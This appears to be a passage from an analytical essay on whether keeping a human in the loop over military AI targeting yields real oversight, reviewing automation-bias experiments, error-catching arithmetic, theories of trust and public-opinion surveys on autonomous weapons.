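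Official policy may matter even more. American officers learn that commanders must exercise appropriate human judgement, so some who say a human should decide may be repeating a rule. Officers could also feel pressure to support autonomy now that Hegseth has announced a command for autonomous warfare. Lushenko removed names from the answers and varied nine features at once, which makes it harder for an officer to work out which answer is expected. Comments to journalists lack these safeguards. Deptula, Votel, Korsak and Coffman can speak freely because they have retired, but none has commanded forces with the AI of 2026, and a reporter chose whom to call.

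A recent publication date can also hide older survey answers. *AI, trust, and the war room* appeared in January 2026, but its survey dates from October 2023, before US forces used AI on a large scale against Iran. *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems* (Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka, 2025) also draws on a survey of Australian academy cadets, apparently the one from 2019. The 2019 cadets answered more than three and a half years before ChatGPT was released, and many of them have probably become officers since.

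A better comparison would give officers and a sample of the public the same account of the launcher strike, with the same error rates, and ask each person to choose between approval by an officer, a thirty-second veto and no human step. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public, but it examined how people use a machine's advice, not who they think should decide.

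## Does a human with the final say really decide?

People who want a human to make the final decision expect that person to judge each case and refuse some. In the launcher case, they expect an officer to notice that the software has mistaken a farm truck for a launcher and to stop the strike. Researchers have tested this expectation by observing how people respond to a machine's advice in simulated military tasks. In two experiments, people usually deferred to a robot when it contradicted them at random. In another, trainee officers almost completely ignored the machine's advice, even when it was right.

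### Relying on a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two kinds of error that result. An officer makes an error of commission by approving a strike on a bus because the software labelled it a launcher, and an error of omission by overlooking a clinic because the software did not mark it.

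Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than the alternative. Calibrated trust matches how reliable a system is at a given task, so it avoids both over-reliance and algorithm aversion. An officer with calibrated trust might accept the software's identification of tanks in open desert but check every vehicle it reports in a village.

The usual military example of automation bias is the Patriot, an American air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Almost everything in the sky was friendly. The first 30 days saw 41,000 aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the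 Automation Bias Curve*, blame both human and machine failures, including errors in automated tracking and identification and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Breaking Defense, which quotes him, adds that the F-18 was lost after the Army introduced new measures meant to put humans firmly in control.

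Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin illustrate algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Stanley Center gives the opposite account, in which Aegis misidentified the plane and the crew trusted the system too much.

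Official accounts support the first version better, though not completely. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Aegis picked up the airliner's civilian signal, but an operator wrongly linked the plane with a military signal from an aircraft on the ground. A sailor checked the flight schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark and the plane was late. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reported at the time that Navy investigators found the crew had also misread the system's data, thinking the plane was descending at the speed of a fighter when it was climbing slowly. The crew seem to have misunderstood correct information more than they distrusted it.

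*Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both disasters to a third cause, the way armed forces develop and buy software. Because experts can explain the same accident in three ways, accidents are a poor guide to how often people trust machines too much or too little. Experiments can measure this because the researchers know when the machine is wrong.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn gave a simple military task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents looked at a picture of an aeroplane and used the shape of its wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could see only part of the plane.

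In most rounds an adviser then gave its own identification, and respondents could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those who knew a little more, and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with no background in AI tend to avoid it, while a little knowledge makes people overconfident in it.

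The curve shows who followed the AI's advice, but following it is a mistake only when the advice is bad. Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. People who do that poorly have good reason to accept help, especially from an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

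| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| … when the adviser had passed extensive testing | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| … when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
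| Did not switch to a correct answer on the AI's advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The researchers report two sets of switching rates and do not explain why they differ. In both, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did.

The fourth and fifth rows give the best evidence of calibrated trust. Cadets followed a well-tested adviser nearly twice as often as one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group.

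Cadets were also less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI's advice when it was wrong. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. Counting only rounds in which it was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimate that cadets followed it in 8.3% of their answers and the public in 18.2%.

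The last row, in which both groups appear to reject good advice almost half the time, probably exaggerates their aversion to it. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the experiment used AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The researchers counted 516, so their total must include many rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

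The cadets seem to have been better calibrated, but the reason is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. In their analysis, knowing more about AI did not significantly predict who resisted wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the public in nationality, and they answered three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar.

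The cadets were volunteers, and those who ignored the email invitation may have been less careful. The task was hypothetical, and the typical cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. Limits of seven and ten seconds created some pressure, but far less than an officer would feel after being awake all night and believing that a launcher was about to fire. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it does not show whether cadets would notice a danger that the software had failed to flag.

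### Advice about whether to kill

Two older experiments found much more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played the operator of an armed drone, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each one marking enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

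The first experiment had 135 participants in a laboratory and the second had 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first and 67% in the second. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 62% and 67% of cases. Participants' first answers were usually right, so a robot that contradicted them at random was usually wrong. When it disagreed, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second.

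In the second experiment, participants deferred 65% of the time even to a plain machine with no human face that displayed its verdict in a text box. They still used some judgement, since they were more likely to stick to their own view when they felt confident or had first seen civilians. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military targeting and that future studies should include soldiers.

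An Australian study used a task closer to operating a real weapon and found almost the opposite. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, 2024) studied 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each controlled a simulated remote gun protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 filmed scenes in which a stranger appeared, and the rules allowed them to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some scenes had labels like those of an AI system that recognises objects, and some of those labels were wrong.

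The labels, right or wrong, had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the correct decision. The object the stranger was carrying mattered much more. The format of the published coefficients suggests that they come from an ordinary logistic model. If so, in one set of clearer clips, trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only about 29% of the time when he had a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels could have prevented many of those mistakes but apparently did not. With only 81 trainees, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

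Dobos and colleagues suspect that the trainees ignored the labels partly because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. But Holbrook's robot also told participants that it could make mistakes, and they followed it anyway. A better explanation may be that the trainees could see more for themselves. They were watching the stranger on the screen, while Holbrook's participants had only a faint memory of a symbol. If that is right, an officer with live video of the truck is more likely to exercise judgement, good or bad, than one who receives only a map reference and a score.

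Advice can also change how people weigh lives. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work with an adviser for three months. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. The cadets then chose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest deaths overall, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 cadets changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

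Cadets changed 49% of their choices after advice from the robot and 48% after advice from the human. Some might have changed their minds anyway, since the study had no group that answered twice without advice. But the result is a reason to compare officers who rely on software with officers who rely on human analysts, because both may defer to the same degree.

Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets all gave an answer before they heard the advice. An officer using a decision-support system will often see the recommendation first and have no earlier opinion to defend. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes this kind of problem in civilian settings, where a person can remain responsible for a decision while the system shapes what they notice and how confident they feel. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the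 advice, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but that is weak evidence that they would work in a command post.

### A hundred recommendations

Suppose the software recommends 100 strikes and is wrong about 10 of them. One officer catches three of the errors and another catches eight. Each also refuses nine of the 90 correct recommendations, out of caution or algorithm aversion.

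| Officer | Wrong strikes | Correct strikes | Total refusals | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| Catches 30% of errors | 7 | 81 | 12 | 8% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 2 | 81 | 17 | 2.4% |

The officer who catches 30% of the wrong recommendations prevents three wrong strikes but also lets nine real launchers keep firing. Nine of this officer's 12 refusals per 100 recommendations are therefore mistakes, even though refusing that many might look like independent judgement. The officer who catches 80% prevents eight wrong strikes and also lets nine real launchers keep firing.

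More accurate software can lead to more wrong strikes if the person checking it catches a smaller share of its errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on checking AI output in fields where errors are very costly, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues similarly found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose developers halve the error rate to five in 100, but the careful officer relaxes and catches only 30% of errors. An average of 3.5 wrong strikes would remain, compared with two before.

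Lack of time has a similar effect. Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, and a proper check takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors. One officer can then check 30 recommendations an hour. If 30 arrive in an hour, three are wrong on average and 0.6 get through. If 100 arrive, the officer can check 30 and approve the other 70 unread, and 7.6 of the ten errors get through. At 300 an hour, the officer catches only 8% of the 30 errors and 27.6 get through, though the records would still show that a human had approved every strike.

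The officer could instead give each of the 100 recommendations 36 seconds, but that would help only if a look that short caught more than 24% of the errors. A better remedy is to assign more officers, though armed forces often adopt the software to need fewer people. Kahn and colleagues describe an American corps in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each of the 20 was responsible for 100 times as many as each person in the earlier cell.

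A human can also make the important choice long before anyone reviews a particular target. Early reports about Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, described operators with only seconds to review each target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept. If that level is 80% and the system's confidence figures are accurate, the commander has accepted about one error in five before any review begins. A reviewer can then reduce the error rate only by using information the system does not have.

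### What to check before accepting that a human decides

The first figure to check is the time available for each decision in the busiest hour, because an average over a whole campaign hides the periods when officers were most rushed. The average of one target every three minutes in the Iran campaign means little unless we know how many officers shared the work and what else they had to do. It also helps to know how long a proper check takes, which the armed forces could measure in exercises.

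The next question is what the person sees. An officer with the original video and a second source can catch an error that an officer who sees only the software's summary cannot. The display matters too, since the crew of the Vincennes had correct data in front of them and misread it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, so buyers should ask these questions before signing a contract.

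The person also needs real authority to refuse. The first thing to check is whether the system must wait for the person's approval (a human "in the loop") or acts unless the person stops it (a human "on the loop"). Even if it must wait, the rules may favour approval, for example if approving takes one click but refusing requires a written explanation to a superior. It also matters who can overrule a refusal and what happened to the last officer who refused.

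The refusal rate is more useful alongside the software's error rate. If the software is wrong 10% of the time and officers refuse only 1% of its recommendations, they accept at least nine in ten of its errors. A high refusal rate is weaker evidence, because officers may be refusing correct recommendations. Trainers can measure how many errors officers catch by hiding known errors among the recommendations in an exercise. If officers catch 40 out of 50, their catch rate is about 80%, give or take 11 points. Trainers should spread the 50 errors over many sessions, so that errors are as rare in the exercise as they are in service.

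## What the answers show about trust in military AI

People who want a human to make the final decision would all give the same answer in a poll, but their reasons differ. Some doubt the software, and would be reassured if army exercises showed that officers caught 80% of its errors. Others doubt the army that uses it, and might not be impressed by the army's own figure. Still others think that people ought to decide whom to kill, however good the software and however honest the army.

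### Telling the reasons apart

A person's own words sometimes show what their concern is. Someone who says that a computer can't tell a truck from a launcher distrusts the machine. Someone who expects officers to blame the computer for their own mistakes distrusts the army. Someone who says that machines shouldn't kill people is talking about who ought to decide.

Many answers are harder to classify. In a British focus group run by Hadlington and colleagues, a participant began by discussing how far to trust the military and ended by saying that technology is "only as good as the people creating it". The remark could express distrust of the military, the developers or the software. An interviewer could find out which by changing one fact in the launcher case and asking again.

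| Reason for wanting a human | Change that should weaken it | Change that should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of the machine | Tests show that the software makes half as many errors as officers | A different army uses the same software |
| Distrust of the organisation | Outside inspectors see every strike record and publish their findings | The army announces a lower error rate |
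| A view about who ought to decide | None, unless a person approves the strike | Better software or stricter inspection |

People often have several reasons, so the interviewer should also combine the changes. Someone might reject better software or inspectors alone but accept the two together. Only those who still refuse are likely to hold a view that no reliability would change. In the drone experiment, about a third of Americans kept the human pilot despite a much higher risk to civilians. The researchers varied the risk but not the organisation using the drone, so that third may include people who distrusted the organisation.

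### Trusting a machine or relying on it

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting the software at all. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, starts from what it means for one person to trust another to do something. The person who trusts is confident that the other will do it, believes that the other is competent, and stands to lose if the other fails. Ryan also requires that the person who trusts could feel betrayed and believes that the other acts out of goodwill or a sense of obligation.

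An officer can be confident in targeting software, think it competent and be harmed if it fails. But the software feels no goodwill and accepts no obligations, so Ryan concludes that the officer can rely on it but not trust it. In some theories, trusting someone just means calculating that they will act as expected, whatever their motives. Ryan thinks this is only reliance, and that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

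The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) reaches a similar conclusion on engineering grounds. She argues in *AI & Global Governance* that nobody should need to trust an AI system, because its makers can test how likely it is to do its job and keep records of who did what and why. Her example is the driverless car. After every fatal crash up to then, the world learned within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did, and the company had to answer for it.

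An army could keep equally good records of the launcher strike, but it would probably classify them, and the people with the most reason to read them might live in enemy territory. Testing is also harder in war, because an enemy will disguise launchers in ways the testers did not think of. A citizen who cannot see the records or repeat the tests still has to trust the army or an inspector. Bryson would probably agree, since the article ends by calling for more trustworthy institutions.

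Ryan also discusses a reply by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who thinks that people can have "quasi-trust" in a machine that appears to them as a social being. Ryan calls this misplaced trust, but people may still report misplaced trust sincerely in a survey. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a research review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), treats what people mean by trust as a separate question from whether they are right to use the word. In one study it cites, people found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

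Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, the belief that the system is ethical and sincere. In a comparison of 20 AI systems, performance was the better indicator of overall trust for some, such as Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones. In the drone experiment, a modest improvement in accuracy changed the choice of about half the sample. That may not contradict the finding about killer drones, because a drone that kills fewer civilians by mistake performs better and also does less wrong.

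### Acceptance, trust and calibrated trust

Accepting a military system means being willing to let armed forces use it. People can accept a system without trusting it, as some American officers did when they supported machine-run tactics more than they trusted them. Others trust a system but reject a particular use of it. For example, someone might rely on software to find a launcher but insist that an officer approve the strike.

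Stated trust may not predict how people act. Everett and colleagues cite a study in several cultures in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. A commander therefore cannot assume that officers who say they distrust the software will check its recommendations.

Calibrated trust also depends on facts about the system. Suppose the software identifies launchers correctly 99% of the time in open desert and 80% of the time in villages. An officer who expects it to be right 90% of the time everywhere trusts it too little in the desert and too much in the villages, where mistakes endanger the most civilians. A poll finding that 60% of people trust a weapon cannot show whether the public's trust is calibrated, because respondents do not know these rates and sometimes nobody does.

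### A scale for attitudes to AI in defence

Five of the six researchers behind the British focus groups also built a questionnaire, the Attitudes toward AI in Defense scale. In April 2022 they asked 1,590 people to rate 29 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each statement began "The use of AI in Defense could…" and ended with a phrase such as "save lives" or "be used to spy on us".

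The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that the same person tends to answer similarly. They identified the groups in half of the sample and checked them on the other half. Fifteen statements remained, in two groups.

Nine of them describe positive outcomes, including protecting frontline staff from serious harm, helping in humanitarian crises and speeding up critical decisions. The other six describe negative outcomes: spying, hacking, unethical use by those in power, subversion by terrorists, errors that cause collateral damage, and unforeseen consequences.

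The researchers report that these two factors, expected benefits and expected harms, explain 42.5% of the variance in people's answers. That figure seems to refer to the longer list of statements, since the detailed results for the final 15 imply about 50%. With either figure, the two factors leave much of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

The two scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so people who expected more benefits did not tend to expect fewer harms. On average, respondents leaned towards agreeing with both, scoring about 3.6 for benefits and 3.7 for harms. This may be largely due to the word "could", since a person can believe that AI could save lives and could also kill the wrong people without having decided which is more likely. Subtracting one score from the other would therefore not measure public support.

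The scale also has no statement about the final decision. The researchers dropped the statement that AI could "override essential human input in critical situations" because it did not fit either factor well enough, and "be morally wrong" because it was related to both. These are normal statistical reasons for shortening a questionnaire, but the cuts removed the statements most likely to detect principled opposition.

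Four of the six remaining negative statements are about people who might misuse the technology, such as hackers or leaders. A high score for harms may therefore reflect distrust of people more than of machines. A high score for benefits is ambiguous too, because the researchers meant "defense" to include police work and search and rescue. Someone who would never let software approve a strike could still give a high score because they are thinking of a drone that finds lost sailors. A ministry could use the scale to track whether general expectations change after an accident, but would need other questions to learn who people think should decide.

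People's general attitudes to AI are linked to their views of military AI. Hadlington and colleagues summarise a 2023 Estonian study by Lillemäe, Talves and Wagner, in which people with positive attitudes to AI also viewed military AI more favourably and thought it less risky. People who saw AI as a threat thought its military use riskier and had more doubts about its ability to make decisions. This agrees with the nine-country survey, in which belief in AI's benefits was the best predictor of support.

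But people who like AI can still want a human in control. The Estonian study's title calls the country a "techno-optimistic society". Yet Wolfgang Wagner, a social psychologist at the University of Tartu, concluded from an Estonian-led European project that most civilians would accept self-driving military vehicles only if a human controlled them at all times, according to Research in Estonia's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, study shows* (2022).

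### Whom people trust with decisions about AI

Measuring distrust of the organisation requires separate questions, such as the one in ITIF's February 2026 poll. Morning Consult asked Americans whom they trusted on AI decisions, and 22% named an independent scientific or ethics review board, 14% the military and 14% AI companies, while 25% were not sure.

Respondents seem to have picked one institution each, so some of the 86% of Americans who did not choose the military, such as those who chose the review board, may still have considerable confidence in it. An earlier American survey, published by Zhang and Dafoe in 2019, measured confidence in each institution separately. It found that 49% had confidence in the military to develop AI in the public's interest, almost the same as the 50% for university researchers. Opinion may have changed since, but the difference in question format probably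 explains much of the gap between 49% and 14%.

In the same poll, 53% would let AI companies restrict how their technology is used. Given the 14% for AI companies, many of those people must want a company to be able to refuse autonomous weapons without trusting companies above everyone else. They may think that two organisations should have to agree before a machine can kill. It would be going too far to read the 53% as confidence in Anthropic or its competitors.

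### Whether a human in the loop creates trust

Governments often promise human control to reassure people, and there is some evidence that it works. The American officers who rated randomly varied systems trusted those under partial human control somewhat more than fully autonomous ones.

In *Trust in AI*, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that the promise is no longer enough. They wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and it builds on a report by QinetiQ, a company that sells technology to armed forces. One reason they give is that a promise about lethal action covers only a small part of what AI does in a headquarters. Software may also summarise intelligence, compare plans and filter what reaches the commander, who may never learn what it left out. They doubt that there is much more human agency when an officer orders a strike based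 on this material than when a machine handles the whole decision.

They propose that people need to trust five things: the army's purpose in using the AI, the data, the processing, the output, and the organisation around it. They describe the five as multiplicative, so if trust in any one is zero, overall trust is zero. Suppose an officer scores trust in each from 0 to 1, giving the data 0.2 and the other four 0.9. Overall trust is then 0.13 (0.9⁴ × 0.2). If a careful human check raised trust in the output to 1, overall trust would rise only to 0.15.

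Balis and O'Neill do not measure any of this. The formula is also too strict in one respect, because an officer who can watch live video of the truck does not need to trust the original data very much. But this example supports their main argument, since the officer's approval is worth more only if there is an independent source to check, and a promise to keep a human in the loop does not guarantee that there will be one.

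The experiments in which people deferred to a robot that contradicted them at random also support Balis and O'Neill. A study of simulated drone strikes, cited by Everett and colleagues, supports them too. It found that people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI had assisted them. Many members of the public want a human to decide so that someone will be accountable for mistakes, but an AI's help may make that person feel less responsible.

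The RUSI paper describes another way to build confidence. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the equipment. The army helped to restore it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a machine-packed parachute chosen at random. The supervisor therefore could not prepare one good parachute and neglect the rest, and the jump put the supervisor's own life at risk. An army could use similar random checks for targeting software, but it could not easily recreate the shared risk, because the people in danger from a wrong strike would be the patients in the clinic.

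Balis and O'Neill set ethical and legal questions aside, so their argument has little force against people who want human control because they believe a human ought to decide who dies, rather than to make the machine more trustworthy. These people could accept everything in the paper about weak oversight and conclude that officers need more time and better evidence, or that armies should use less AI. Balis and O'Neill would rather reorganise headquarters and retrain commanders than add controls over the technology.

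### Whether better information would reduce opposition

Hadlington and colleagues recommend better communication to allay the public's fears. In Estonian World's *Most people yet to accept driverless military robots, Estonian-led study shows*, Camilla Guldahl Cooper, who teaches operational law at the Norwegian Defence University College, goes further and predicts that people will overcome the trust issue once they understand unmanned military systems better. Cooper also wants the machines to have to stop or involve a human if civilians are at risk. This limit might well reassure people, but it would do so by changing how the weapon works rather than by improving their understanding of it.

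Information is most likely to help with beliefs about accuracy, since many Americans assume that an autonomous drone is less accurate than a piloted one. Good evidence that a real weapon performs much better than they expect could change many minds, though honest information would reduce support in any places where it performs worse.

Correcting other mistakes could make people more worried. The British participants who thought that AI only follows its programmers' instructions would have a new reason to fear it once they learned otherwise. Many participants also assumed that armed forces were already using various AI technologies. Hadlington and colleagues listed this as a misconception in 2022, but the drones now used in Ukraine have brought some of those assumptions closer to the truth.

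Several objections don't rest on factual mistakes. Lawyers disagree about who would be responsible for a machine's wrongful strike, so a well-informed person has good reason to keep asking. The fear that those in power will use AI unethically is a prediction about people, which a fact sheet can't disprove. People who object on principle would also still object if they were fully informed.

Explaining how the software works may not increase trust either. Everett and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether people trust AI more when they can interpret it. Balis and O'Neill warn that an explanation is a story about a decision, and can be compelling but untrue. People who distrust a ministry may also discount whatever it publishes. Test results from the independent review board that Americans preferred might persuade more of them than the same results from the army.

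A ministry could test whether information reduces opposition by giving a random half of a sample an accurate briefing, including the bad news. It could then ask everyone some factual questions and whether software should be allowed to approve the launcher strike. If those who read the briefing knew more but were just as opposed, ignorance would not be the main cause of opposition. America's youngest adults claimed the most knowledge of AI and were the most opposed to letting it select targets, which is a reason not to assume that a briefing would reduce opposition.

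### What a ministry could do with the findings

The three reasons for wanting a human to decide call for different responses. If people worry about errors, a ministry can improve the software and publish its tests. If they distrust the ministry itself, giving outside inspectors access would help more than publishing more official figures. If they believe a human ought to decide, the ministry can require an officer's approval, or it can openly reject their view and explain why.

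A ministry could also use the same research to win public support for a weapon without improving it. Everett and colleagues warn that readers can easily treat findings about what increases trust as advice on making systems more trusted, whether or not those systems deserve trust. For example, a ministry might learn from the defence scale that people readily agree that AI could protect frontline staff, and then repeat that claim in every announcement without changing the software.

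Consultation, unlike communication, gives the public a chance to change the plan. According to research in Estonia, civilians rarely have a say in military decisions even though governments usually buy defence systems with public money. One British participant saw little point in informing people without a public consultation, because the military could listen to their outrage and carry on regardless. Another accepted that the public could not know military secrets but thought it could know "the greater ethical argument".

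People can discuss whether an officer must approve a strike without knowing how the software recognises a launcher. A ministry could publish draft rules for missile defence, for buildings with people inside and for drones that lose their radio link, and ask the public where it would require human approval. The ministry should then report which answers changed the rules and why it rejected the others, so that participants can tell whether their answers were considered.

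Most people accepting the final rules would not show that the weapon deserved trust. Suppose 70% of people in one country accept targeting software that nobody has tested in villages, while only 30% in another accept software that inspectors have found to make half as many errors as human crews. The second system is better, despite its lower support. Pekarev notes that American wartime policymakers have long tried to anticipate public reaction to their decisions. A government can learn from such forecasts whether a weapon will cause protests, but not whether it will hit a clinic.

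To find that out, the government needs error rates from the places where the army will use the software, and evidence of how many errors the approving officers catch. It also has to keep checking, because an enemy who learns to disguise launchers as farm trucks could make a well-tested system dangerous within weeks. The public would probably not hear of the problem until after a wrongful strike. Balis and O'Neill suggest a standard of "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the rules that keep aircraft airworthy throughout their service.
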